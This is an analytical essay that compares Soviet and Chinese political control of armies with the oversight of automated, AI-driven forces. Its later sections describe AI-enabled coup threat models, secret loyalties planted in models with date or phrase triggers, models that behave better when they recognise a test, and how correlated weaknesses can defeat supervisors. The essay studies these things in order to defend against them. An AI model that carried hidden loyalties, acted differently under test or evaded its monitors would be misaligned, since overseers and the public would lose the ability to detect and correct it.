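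There is no sign that the Directorate warned Gorbachev or tried to stop Yazov. It was no longer quite the body that the party had rebuilt in 1958, because in 1990 the party had given up its constitutional monopoly of power and Gorbachev had ordered the army's political bodies to become organs of the state. But even a stronger Directorate would have struggled to find anyone to warn. A political officer who suspected Yazov could not safely tell the ministry, which Yazov ran, or the KGB, which Kryuchkov ran. The Central Committee's secretariat was asking local party committees to support the emergency, and Gorbachev, the general secretary, was under guard with his telephones cut off.

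Brusstar and Jones distinguish between orders to send troops into a city and orders to use them against people. During the August coup, nearly all the senior commanders obeyed the first kind of order. Tanks of the Taman and Kantemir divisions drove into Moscow on 19 August, and there is no evidence that any general at Yazov's briefing objected. Popular accounts of soldiers refusing to act concern the second kind. 17 Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup* states that troops and elite KGB units refused to fire on the demonstrators or disperse them, and The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* describes officers who defied orders to shoot.

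On 20 August a group of generals and KGB officers met to plan an assault on the White House, the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, later testified that he had thought the operation a "dubious idea" but had not said so. He had already taken part in two planning sessions with the KGB that month. Meanwhile, he and Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force, were privately promising Yeltsin's side that they would disobey an order to attack. That night Yazov heard how large the crowd around the building was, took Shaposhnikov's advice and halted the troops.

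Few units changed sides, and Yazov never gave the army the final order to advance, so nobody knows how many of its officers would have refused. Most of the testimony dates from after the coup had failed, when officers had reason to say they had been reluctant. This makes Grachev's admission that he kept quiet more believable. The claim of outright refusal may be truer of the KGB's special units, whose officers later described refusing to carry out the assault.

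The officers had good reasons to hesitate. An assault would have meant heavy bloodshed and perhaps civil war. In April 1989 troops broke up a rally in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, leaving twenty people dead, and the public blamed the army. The Moscow Times argues that after such killings in the Caucasus and the Baltic republics, the general secretary and the defence minister were for the first time afraid to admit that the army had acted on their orders. An officer outside the White House could expect the same treatment. The coup was therefore checked by the reluctance of the people who would have to do the shooting, which no party regulation had created and which machines may not share.

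The 1991 coup attempt also broke the pattern of the earlier leadership fights. The KGB chairman and the defence minister were again on the same side, but this time they lost. The Central Committee had settled the fights of 1957 and 1964, so the winners needed only Zhukov's support and some military aircraft in the first, and the army's inaction in the second. The 1991 plotters needed the army to storm a building in front of a crowd, and having the defence minister on their side was not enough to make it do so.

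The political organs were abolished soon after the coup. Stephen Foye, an analyst for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported that Yeltsin banned political activity in the forces on Russian territory on 22 August. Two days later Gorbachev ordered all parties to stop working in the army, the KGB and the Interior Ministry. On 31 August the army newspaper *Red Star* reported that the political organs had been abolished, in an item translated in JPRS's *Soviet Union Military Affairs* (1991), an American government series. The same issue includes a Soviet magazine article on soldiers' right to refuse unlawful orders, which suggests that some people were now looking to the law for protection against a disloyal minister.

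Shaposhnikov, the new defence minister, announced that he would replace 80 per cent of the military leadership with "younger, more loyal" officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Plan Military Purge* (1991). After Zhukov's fall, the party had changed the minister and strengthened the political officers. The leaders of 1991 could not rely on those steps alone, because much of the high command had obeyed Yazov and the party itself was collapsing.

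### Russia's new directorate

In July 2018 President Vladimir Putin created a Main Military-Political Directorate in the Russian Defence Ministry, and General Andrei Kartapolov became its first head and a deputy minister. Units again have deputy commanders for military-political work, who teach patriotic history and current politics, look after morale and discipline, and deal with soldiers' families. The war in Ukraine has greatly increased their workload.

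The new directorate's name and many of its duties resemble those of the Soviet body, but it belongs to the ministry alone. No ruling party department shares control of it, and regiments have no party organisations to discuss their commanders. Zhukov would probably have liked this arrangement, since it serves the commander's purposes and gives the president little information that the minister has not already seen. For an independent view of the army, the president relies on the military counter-intelligence officers of the FSB, the main successor to the KGB inside Russia.

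The most serious armed challenge to the Russian leadership since then came from outside the regular forces. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary company occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, before its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, accepted a deal and turned back. Most army units neither joined him nor did much to stop him. The directorate's lessons in patriotism may have helped to keep soldiers from joining the mutiny, but they did not lead many soldiers to fight Wagner.

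### The Chinese dismissals

China has kept the older system, in which political commissars share authority with commanders instead of serving as their deputies. The party therefore has more control over daily command than it had in the Soviet army after 1942. China's army belongs to the Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the Central Military Commission that commands it. The commission's Political Work Department manages the commissars and strongly influences promotions.

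In November 2024 the authorities suspended the department's head, Admiral Miao Hua, for "serious violations of discipline". In October 2025 the party expelled him and eight other senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission. An investigation into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman and a member of the Politburo, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, was announced in January 2026, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that their removal from the state commission in August left only two of the original seven members active, including Xi. The other was Zhang Shengmin, who rose through the army's political side and ran its anti-corruption inspectorate.

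The party gave no details of the two generals' offences until 21 September, according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). That day the Politburo approved reports on both cases. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gives the official findings that the two men formed "self-serving cliques", were disloyal and dishonest to the party, and took huge bribes to help others get promoted. The party expelled both men, subject to confirmation by the Central Committee, and military prosecutors took over their cases. In January the army's newspaper had made a sharper political charge, accusing them of undermining the rule that the commission's chairman has the final say.

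The bribery charge is plausible. Selling ranks is an old problem in the Chinese army, and letting a few people control promotions invites it. But the charge does not explain why these men fell when they did. If corruption is as common as the number of cases suggests, the leadership has to choose whom to pursue. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that more than 100 senior commanders have probably fallen since 2022. Unnamed insiders told Li's newspaper, the Epoch Times, that corruption charges would draw attention away from a power struggle within the party. The newspaper is strongly hostile to the party and nobody can check their claim, so it is little more than a rumour.

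Outside analysts have offered other explanations. One is that Zhang gained too much power when Miao and He Weidong fell, and that Xi then brought him down too. Another is that Zhang and Xi disagreed about how soon the army should be ready for a war over Taiwan. Each could be true alongside the bribery. The official account itself accuses Zhang of both corruption and disloyalty, and the public evidence is too thin to tell which mattered more to Xi.

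Zhang's case partly resembles Zhukov's in 1957. Like Zhukov, Zhang was the most prominent soldier in the country and sat in its ruling body. Zhang had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, while few serving Chinese generals have seen any combat. In both cases the party accused a commander of disloyalty without publishing evidence that others could test, and no troops moved to help him.

Zhukov, however, headed a ministry and was trying to keep the party's supervisors out of it. Zhang was deputy to Xi, who both chaired the military commission and led the party, and he is not charged with curbing the political commissars. Zhukov retired on a pension, while Zhang faces prosecution. Khrushchev left nearly all the other marshals in their posts, whereas Xi has removed most of the high command. This makes it harder for officers to unite against Xi, but it also leaves him with fewer experienced people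 to tell him what condition the army is in.

The Soviet leaders blamed the defense minister and tried to fix the problem by restoring the political apparatus under a new head. The sharpest difference in China is that Miao Hua, who headed the Chinese army's political apparatus, was among the first to be removed, along with one of his deputies, He Hongjun. If the charges are true, the department that vouched for officers' loyalty was itself corrupt, and its reports on them may have been worthless for years. Even if the charges are false or exaggerated, Xi did not trust the department. He has turned to the anti-corruption inspectors to watch both the commanders and the commissars, and it is hard to see who within the army would report on the inspectors.

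## What the case implies for automated forces

Khrushchev removed Zhukov, the Soviet Union's most famous soldier, without using troops against him. He had sources of information about the army other than Zhukov, the power to replace him as minister, and marshals who were willing to denounce him. He also knew that any order to resist would have to pass through many officers, each of whom would have to decide whom to obey. These conditions all depended on the army being made up of people. Automated forces, meaning weapons, robots and command software that carry out orders with few or no soldiers in between, would change each of them. Much would then depend on the controllers, the people or bodies able to direct the machines or alter their software.

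Today's drones still need crews, mechanics and staff officers, but armed forces are starting to organise themselves around machines. The American defence department, for example, plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. A joint drone headquarters does not in itself threaten civilian rule, but it may put decisions about the software and credentials of many weapons in fewer offices.

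### What the party would have lost

Automation might well give political leaders better information about the army. A political officer of the 1950s reported twice a month, and his reports depended on his diligence, his courage and how he got on with the colonel. Software can record every order, with the time and the credentials of the person who gave it. If Zhukov had needed to record his school for saboteurs in such a log, Khrushchev could have learned of it without relying on General Mamsurov to tell him.

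But a log helps only if someone outside the controllers' reach can read it and holds a copy the controllers cannot edit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a working example in the version of the AI model Claude that the American company Anthropic built for national security users. A monitor gives users' requests a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot interrupt the model. This is a sensible way to keep military secrets, but it presumably also keeps the monitor's findings within the defence department and its contractors, much as the political officers' reports stayed in Zhukov's ministry unless Zheltov, the head of the Main Political Directorate, took them outside it.

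With automated forces, dismissing a minister would become partly a technical matter. When the leadership announced in October 1957 that Malinovsky was the new minister, the ministry's staff took his orders because they believed the announcement. A machine acts on credentials instead. If a president dismisses a defence minister who still holds the key that the army's drones use to authenticate orders, the drones will obey him until somebody cancels the key, even if his dismissal is public. Whoever can cancel keys, possibly an administrator no politician has heard of, therefore holds part of the power of appointment.

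Automation would also increase the power to shape subordinates. The party influenced officers through their promotions, but this took years, and many still privately agreed with Zhukov about political officers. Whoever directs the training of a military AI model influences how every copy behaves and can change them all with the next version.

Zhukov's deputies could turn on him because they had commands, reputations and ambitions of their own. A minister who commands mainly through software would need fewer such people and so have fewer rivals in the ministry, but each remaining one would matter more. If an order needs the approval of two controllers, either can stop it, much as Zhukov hampered the Presidium's majority in June 1957 by declining to help. But two people can agree to act together more easily than twenty. Khrushchev lost power in 1964 once the head of the KGB opposed him and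 the defence minister would not defend him.

The greatest loss from automating armed forces would be the people who have to decide whether to carry out an order. An order from Zhukov to arrest the Presidium would have gone through generals, colonels and tank crews, and any of them could have stalled or telephoned the KGB. In August 1991, such people's reluctance helped stop the assault on the Russian parliament. Drones lack the reasons soldiers have to hold back, such as relatives in the crowd or fear of standing trial, so they will do so only if someone has built them to.

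### The argument from cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, bases a general argument on this loss. A usurper needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep the government running, and many others who at least do not resist. Because he cannot be sure how many of these people will refuse, he often does not try. If AI systems can do the soldiers' and officials' work, whoever controls the systems no longer needs to persuade those people.

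"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which a small group might use AI to gain control. AI systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or a company's chief executive. They might carry a secret loyalty that somebody planted during development. Or a few people might have sole access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The charges against Zhukov included rough human equivalents of all three: that he treated the armed forces as his private estate, that he was founding a secret school, and that his head of military intelligence reported only to him. Only three men supposedly knew the school's purpose, and one of them went to the Central Committee. A secret loyalty in software would be less likely to be exposed this way, because a hidden instruction in a model has no conscience. The engineers who planted it could still come forward,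 but there might be only one or two of them, and the instruction would keep working after they left.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extended the worry to rulers who already hold power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2025, they listed "AI-enabled autocracies" among the problems that very rapid technological progress could bring. A dictator today has to keep his army and police reasonably content because they can desert him, but automated forces would leave him much freer to ignore what soldiers and police want. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argued that people cannot leave every such problem for more capable AI to solve later, because some decisions will be hard to reverse by then.

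*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reached a related conclusion without assuming that anyone plots. It argued that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, governments have less reason to care what citizens want, even if every step towards automation is lawful and sensible. Even the unelected Soviet leaders of 1957 hid the gravest charge against Zhukov, apparently because they feared how the country would react. They might not have hidden it if they had needed fewer people.

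The argument is persuasive about the direction of change, but it can overstate how dependable human refusal has been. Soldiers usually obey, and even in August 1991 nearly all the senior commanders carried out the order to bring tanks into Moscow. The plotters held back because they doubted that their forces would obey the next order, and an automated force would remove much of that doubt.

The danger can begin before the whole army is automated, because a few units in the capital often decide a coup. A government that automated its palace guard, its riot police and a few drone squadrons could lose the protection that reluctant soldiers provide against a coup, even if most of its army were still human.

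Machines need fuel, ammunition, repairs and electricity, and the workers who provide them can strike. This is a check on a long dictatorship, at least until machines do this work too, but a poor one on a coup, because a force can fight for several days on the supplies it already has.

### Machines that refuse

Machines might be better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders. Nobody can find out in advance whether a colonel will fire on a crowd, and even he may not know, but engineers can test how an AI model responds in thousands of simulated emergencies, including orders to arrest a parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build in such refusals and to test for secret loyalties. The American military already tests each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, by comparing its answers with people's on realistic tasks, and these tests could include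 unlawful orders.

Deciding what is unlawful is difficult because people disagree about it in the most dangerous cases. In June 1957 both the Presidium's majority and the Central Committee had a claim to obedience, and an automated Kremlin guard would have needed a rule about which body prevailed. Khrushchev would probably have fallen under a rule favoring the Presidium and would have survived under one favoring the Central Committee, so whoever wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier, would have decided the contest.

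An unlawful plan can also consist of steps that look lawful, such as closing a road, guarding a government building or shutting down a telephone exchange. If each order goes to a different system, each system may have too little information to recognise a coup. Engineers could design the systems to share information, but then a single fault or intruder could affect them all.

A test covers only one version of the software, and controllers who can install another can remove the refusals or keep them only for other people's orders. Tests can also miss a secret loyalty that depends on a date or phrase no tester tries, and a capable model may behave better when it recognises a test.

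Soldiers also differ from one another more than copies of a model do. During the August 1991 coup, General Grachev kept quiet, while General Shaposhnikov advised the defence minister to halt. A thousand copies of one model, given the same order in the same circumstances, will probably all respond in much the same way. If they all refuse an order to attack a parliament, that is a much better safeguard than the officers' consciences, but if they all obey, none of them will object as Shaposhnikov did.

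Refusals are therefore worth building, but they are only as secure as the control over who may change them. Commanders can fairly object that software that may refuse in battle can endanger the troops who rely on it, and that it gives whoever writes its rules a say in their operations. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic went to court over a version of this problem.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

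American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed his department to put "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic refused to drop either prohibition. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems.

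The government's case was about command. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which belonged to the president, not to "unelected tech executives". His under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

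Soviet commanders had a similar complaint about political officers. A commander who has to call someone else before he acts is slower and less confident, and he still answers for the result if the call goes badly. The department also had a democratic argument that Soviet officers lacked, since voters had elected the president but not Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that it had no veto in practice. Its prohibitions were terms in a contract, and it could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. He also confirmed that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation that Michael had cited.

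On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and set aside the designation under a law on sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "we are very close here". She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

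On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation, applying a broader 2018 procurement law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The judges held by two votes to one that the company's motives did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority answered the argument that Anthropic had no remote switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Neomi Rao, one of the two judges in the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

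The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Lin was describing a model already in service, which the supplier cannot alter, while the appeals judges were considering its replacements, which the supplier trains. Over time, a supplier's influence resembles that of an academy that trains officers but cannot give them orders once they join their regiments. This influence is real, but the military can test each new version and reject it. Any company that replaces Anthropic will also train its own new versions, so excluding Anthropic only transfers this influence to another supplier.

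The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. Her distinction is useful beyond the statute. If a supplier openly refuses to sell for certain purposes, the government can go elsewhere. A supplier that hides a restriction in the software has taken a share of command, and nobody showed that Anthropic had done this. But Anthropic's openness does not fully answer the government's worry, because an army that has built its systems around one model cannot replace it quickly, and the department gave itself up to 180 days to do so.

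On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

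The two prohibitions were a weak safeguard against misuse of the armed forces, because Anthropic could not have detected or stopped a breach. But they did make the government state openly that it wanted them removed, which started a public argument about uses that might otherwise have received little attention.

### Three supervisors and one supplier

An obvious remedy is to have several supervisors, so that a controller who wins over one still has to deal with the others. How much this helps depends on what the supervisors have in common. The following figures are invented for illustration.

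Suppose that three supervisors watch an automated force, and that one honest supervisor is enough to raise the alarm. The force's controllers have a 10 per cent chance of capturing each supervisor, by bribery, threats or tampering with the supervisor's software. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are captured is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they all rely on the same supplier or answer to the same superior, and the controllers can capture them only through that supplier or superior, the chance for each supervisor is still 10 per cent, but the chance that all three are captured rises to one in ten.

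Most real arrangements would be somewhere in between. Suppose the shared supplier has a 2 per cent chance of falling, and all three supervisors fall if it does. To keep each supervisor's total risk at 10 per cent, the separate risk to each must be about 8.2 per cent when the supplier holds. The chance of losing all three is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, which is a little over 2 per cent. A small shared weakness makes complete failure about twenty times as likely, and adding a fourth supervisor hardly helps.

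| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance of losing all three supervisors | Chance of losing all four, if there is a fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A 2 per cent shared risk, the rest independent | About 1 in 49 | About 1 in 50 |
| Entirely dependent on one supplier or superior | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The party's supervision of the army had this weakness because political officers' reports and party members' complaints both went up through the Main Political Directorate. The Directorate answered to the Central Committee as well as the defence minister, which helped because its chief, Zheltov, could bypass the minister. But both channels still depended on the Directorate. If Zheltov had been loyal to Zhukov, as the head of military intelligence apparently was, the Central Committee would have kept receiving reports from its own department and had little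 reason to doubt them.

The KGB gave the leaders an independent second opinion only while its chairman was not working with the defence minister, as he was in 1991.

Buying AI models from several companies may not solve the problem for automated forces, because the companies can share weaknesses. They may train their models on similar data, rent the same data centres or, most importantly, depend on the same customer. Bot Mutiny reports Judge Henderson's warning, in her dissent, that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label. If every supplier gives in, using several models will restrict the military no more than using one. The Pentagon can fairly answer that restraining the armed forces is the job of Congress and the courts, not of its suppliers.

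Independence can also make the force easier to disable. If each of the three independent supervisors could halt the force on its own, the controllers' enemies would need to capture only one of them. With the same 10 per cent risk for each, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the supervisors were fully dependent. It is therefore safer to let many supervisors raise an alarm than to let each of them stop a battle, provided that somebody can act on the alarm.

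### Whom the auditors answer to

The Main Political Directorate is a doubtful model, however well it worked. Its task was to keep the army obedient to about a dozen unelected leaders. Party informers reported what lieutenants said about Khrushchev over a drink, but the party offered no protection to an officer who refused to use force against the public. A government that copied the system for automated forces, with inspectors reporting to the president's office, would protect the president from the generals but give no one protection from the president. It could even make a dictator harder to remove, since the logs used to identify a disloyal minister would also identify a technician who hesitated to carry out an order.

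This objection defeats any proposal simply to restore political officers in electronic form, but it leaves room for supervision by auditors who do not answer to the people who control the machines. Auditors who do answer to the controllers can find theft, faults and disobedient subordinates, but they are of little use when the controllers are the problem. The Directorate's political officers were of little use in 1964 and 1991 for the same reason.

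AI companies face a similar difficulty. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could build up power undetected, and in the end disrupt democratic institutions, if it keeps its most capable systems for internal use and gives only some employees access. Their remedies include rules about who may use the systems and two new bodies inside the company, an oversight board and a technical team. These would probably restrain a rogue engineer better than they would restrain a chief executive, who could replace the members of both bodies unless someone outside the company prevented it.

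Stix and colleagues also want to bring in outsiders by having companies share information about such systems with relevant government agencies. This helps if the government is a check on the company, but much less if the two run an automated force together or if the government takes the company over. Stix and colleagues expect many of the same concerns to remain after a takeover.

Courts, legislatures and the press can act against the controllers. In the Anthropic litigation, Judge Lin could require the government to produce its reasons, and she found that the whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions under review. The government also backed away from its suggestion that Anthropic had a back door into military systems when it had to defend it. In Zhukov's case, Suslov could tell a closed meeting about a school for 2,000 saboteurs, and no independent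 judge could ask him for the plans or hear the officers concerned.

The courts were also slow compared with a coup, which can be over in a day. Lin ruled six months after Trump's order. The appeals court had declined in April to suspend the parallel designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the proceedings, quotes the court as reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In September the majority largely left the defence secretary to balance the risks. Judges may have good reasons to defer to the military in wartime, but a usurper is likely to claim an emergency too.

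Outside auditors would therefore need their powers in advance. A parliamentary inspectorate might keep its own copy of the order logs, test each new version of the software, and hold one of the keys required to install updates. But giving more people access also gives foreign spies more people to approach, and an inspector who delays an urgent repair in wartime may get soldiers killed. Updates are usually less urgent than orders in battle, so they should probably require outside approval, with an emergency procedure that automatically informs the inspectorate.

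Inspectors in a formally separate body can still depend on the leader they are meant to check. The Central Committee overruled the Presidium's majority in June 1957, but many of its members owed Khrushchev their careers, and in October it condemned Zhukov unanimously. A parliament whose members owe their seats to the president may be no better at supervising the president's drones. Longer terms of office, a right for opposition members to see the logs themselves, and published findings would all help, though a government with a large enough majority can usually repeal such rules.

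Auditors also need help from insiders, because they cannot ask about a programme they have never heard of. General Mamsurov could report Zhukov's school because he had a body outside the ministry that he expected to listen. An engineer who finds a hidden instruction in a drone's software would need a similar body to report to. If the controllers also run the ministry, the supplier and the inspectorate, the engineer can turn only to a court, an opposition politician or a newspaper, and may have to break secrecy laws to do so.
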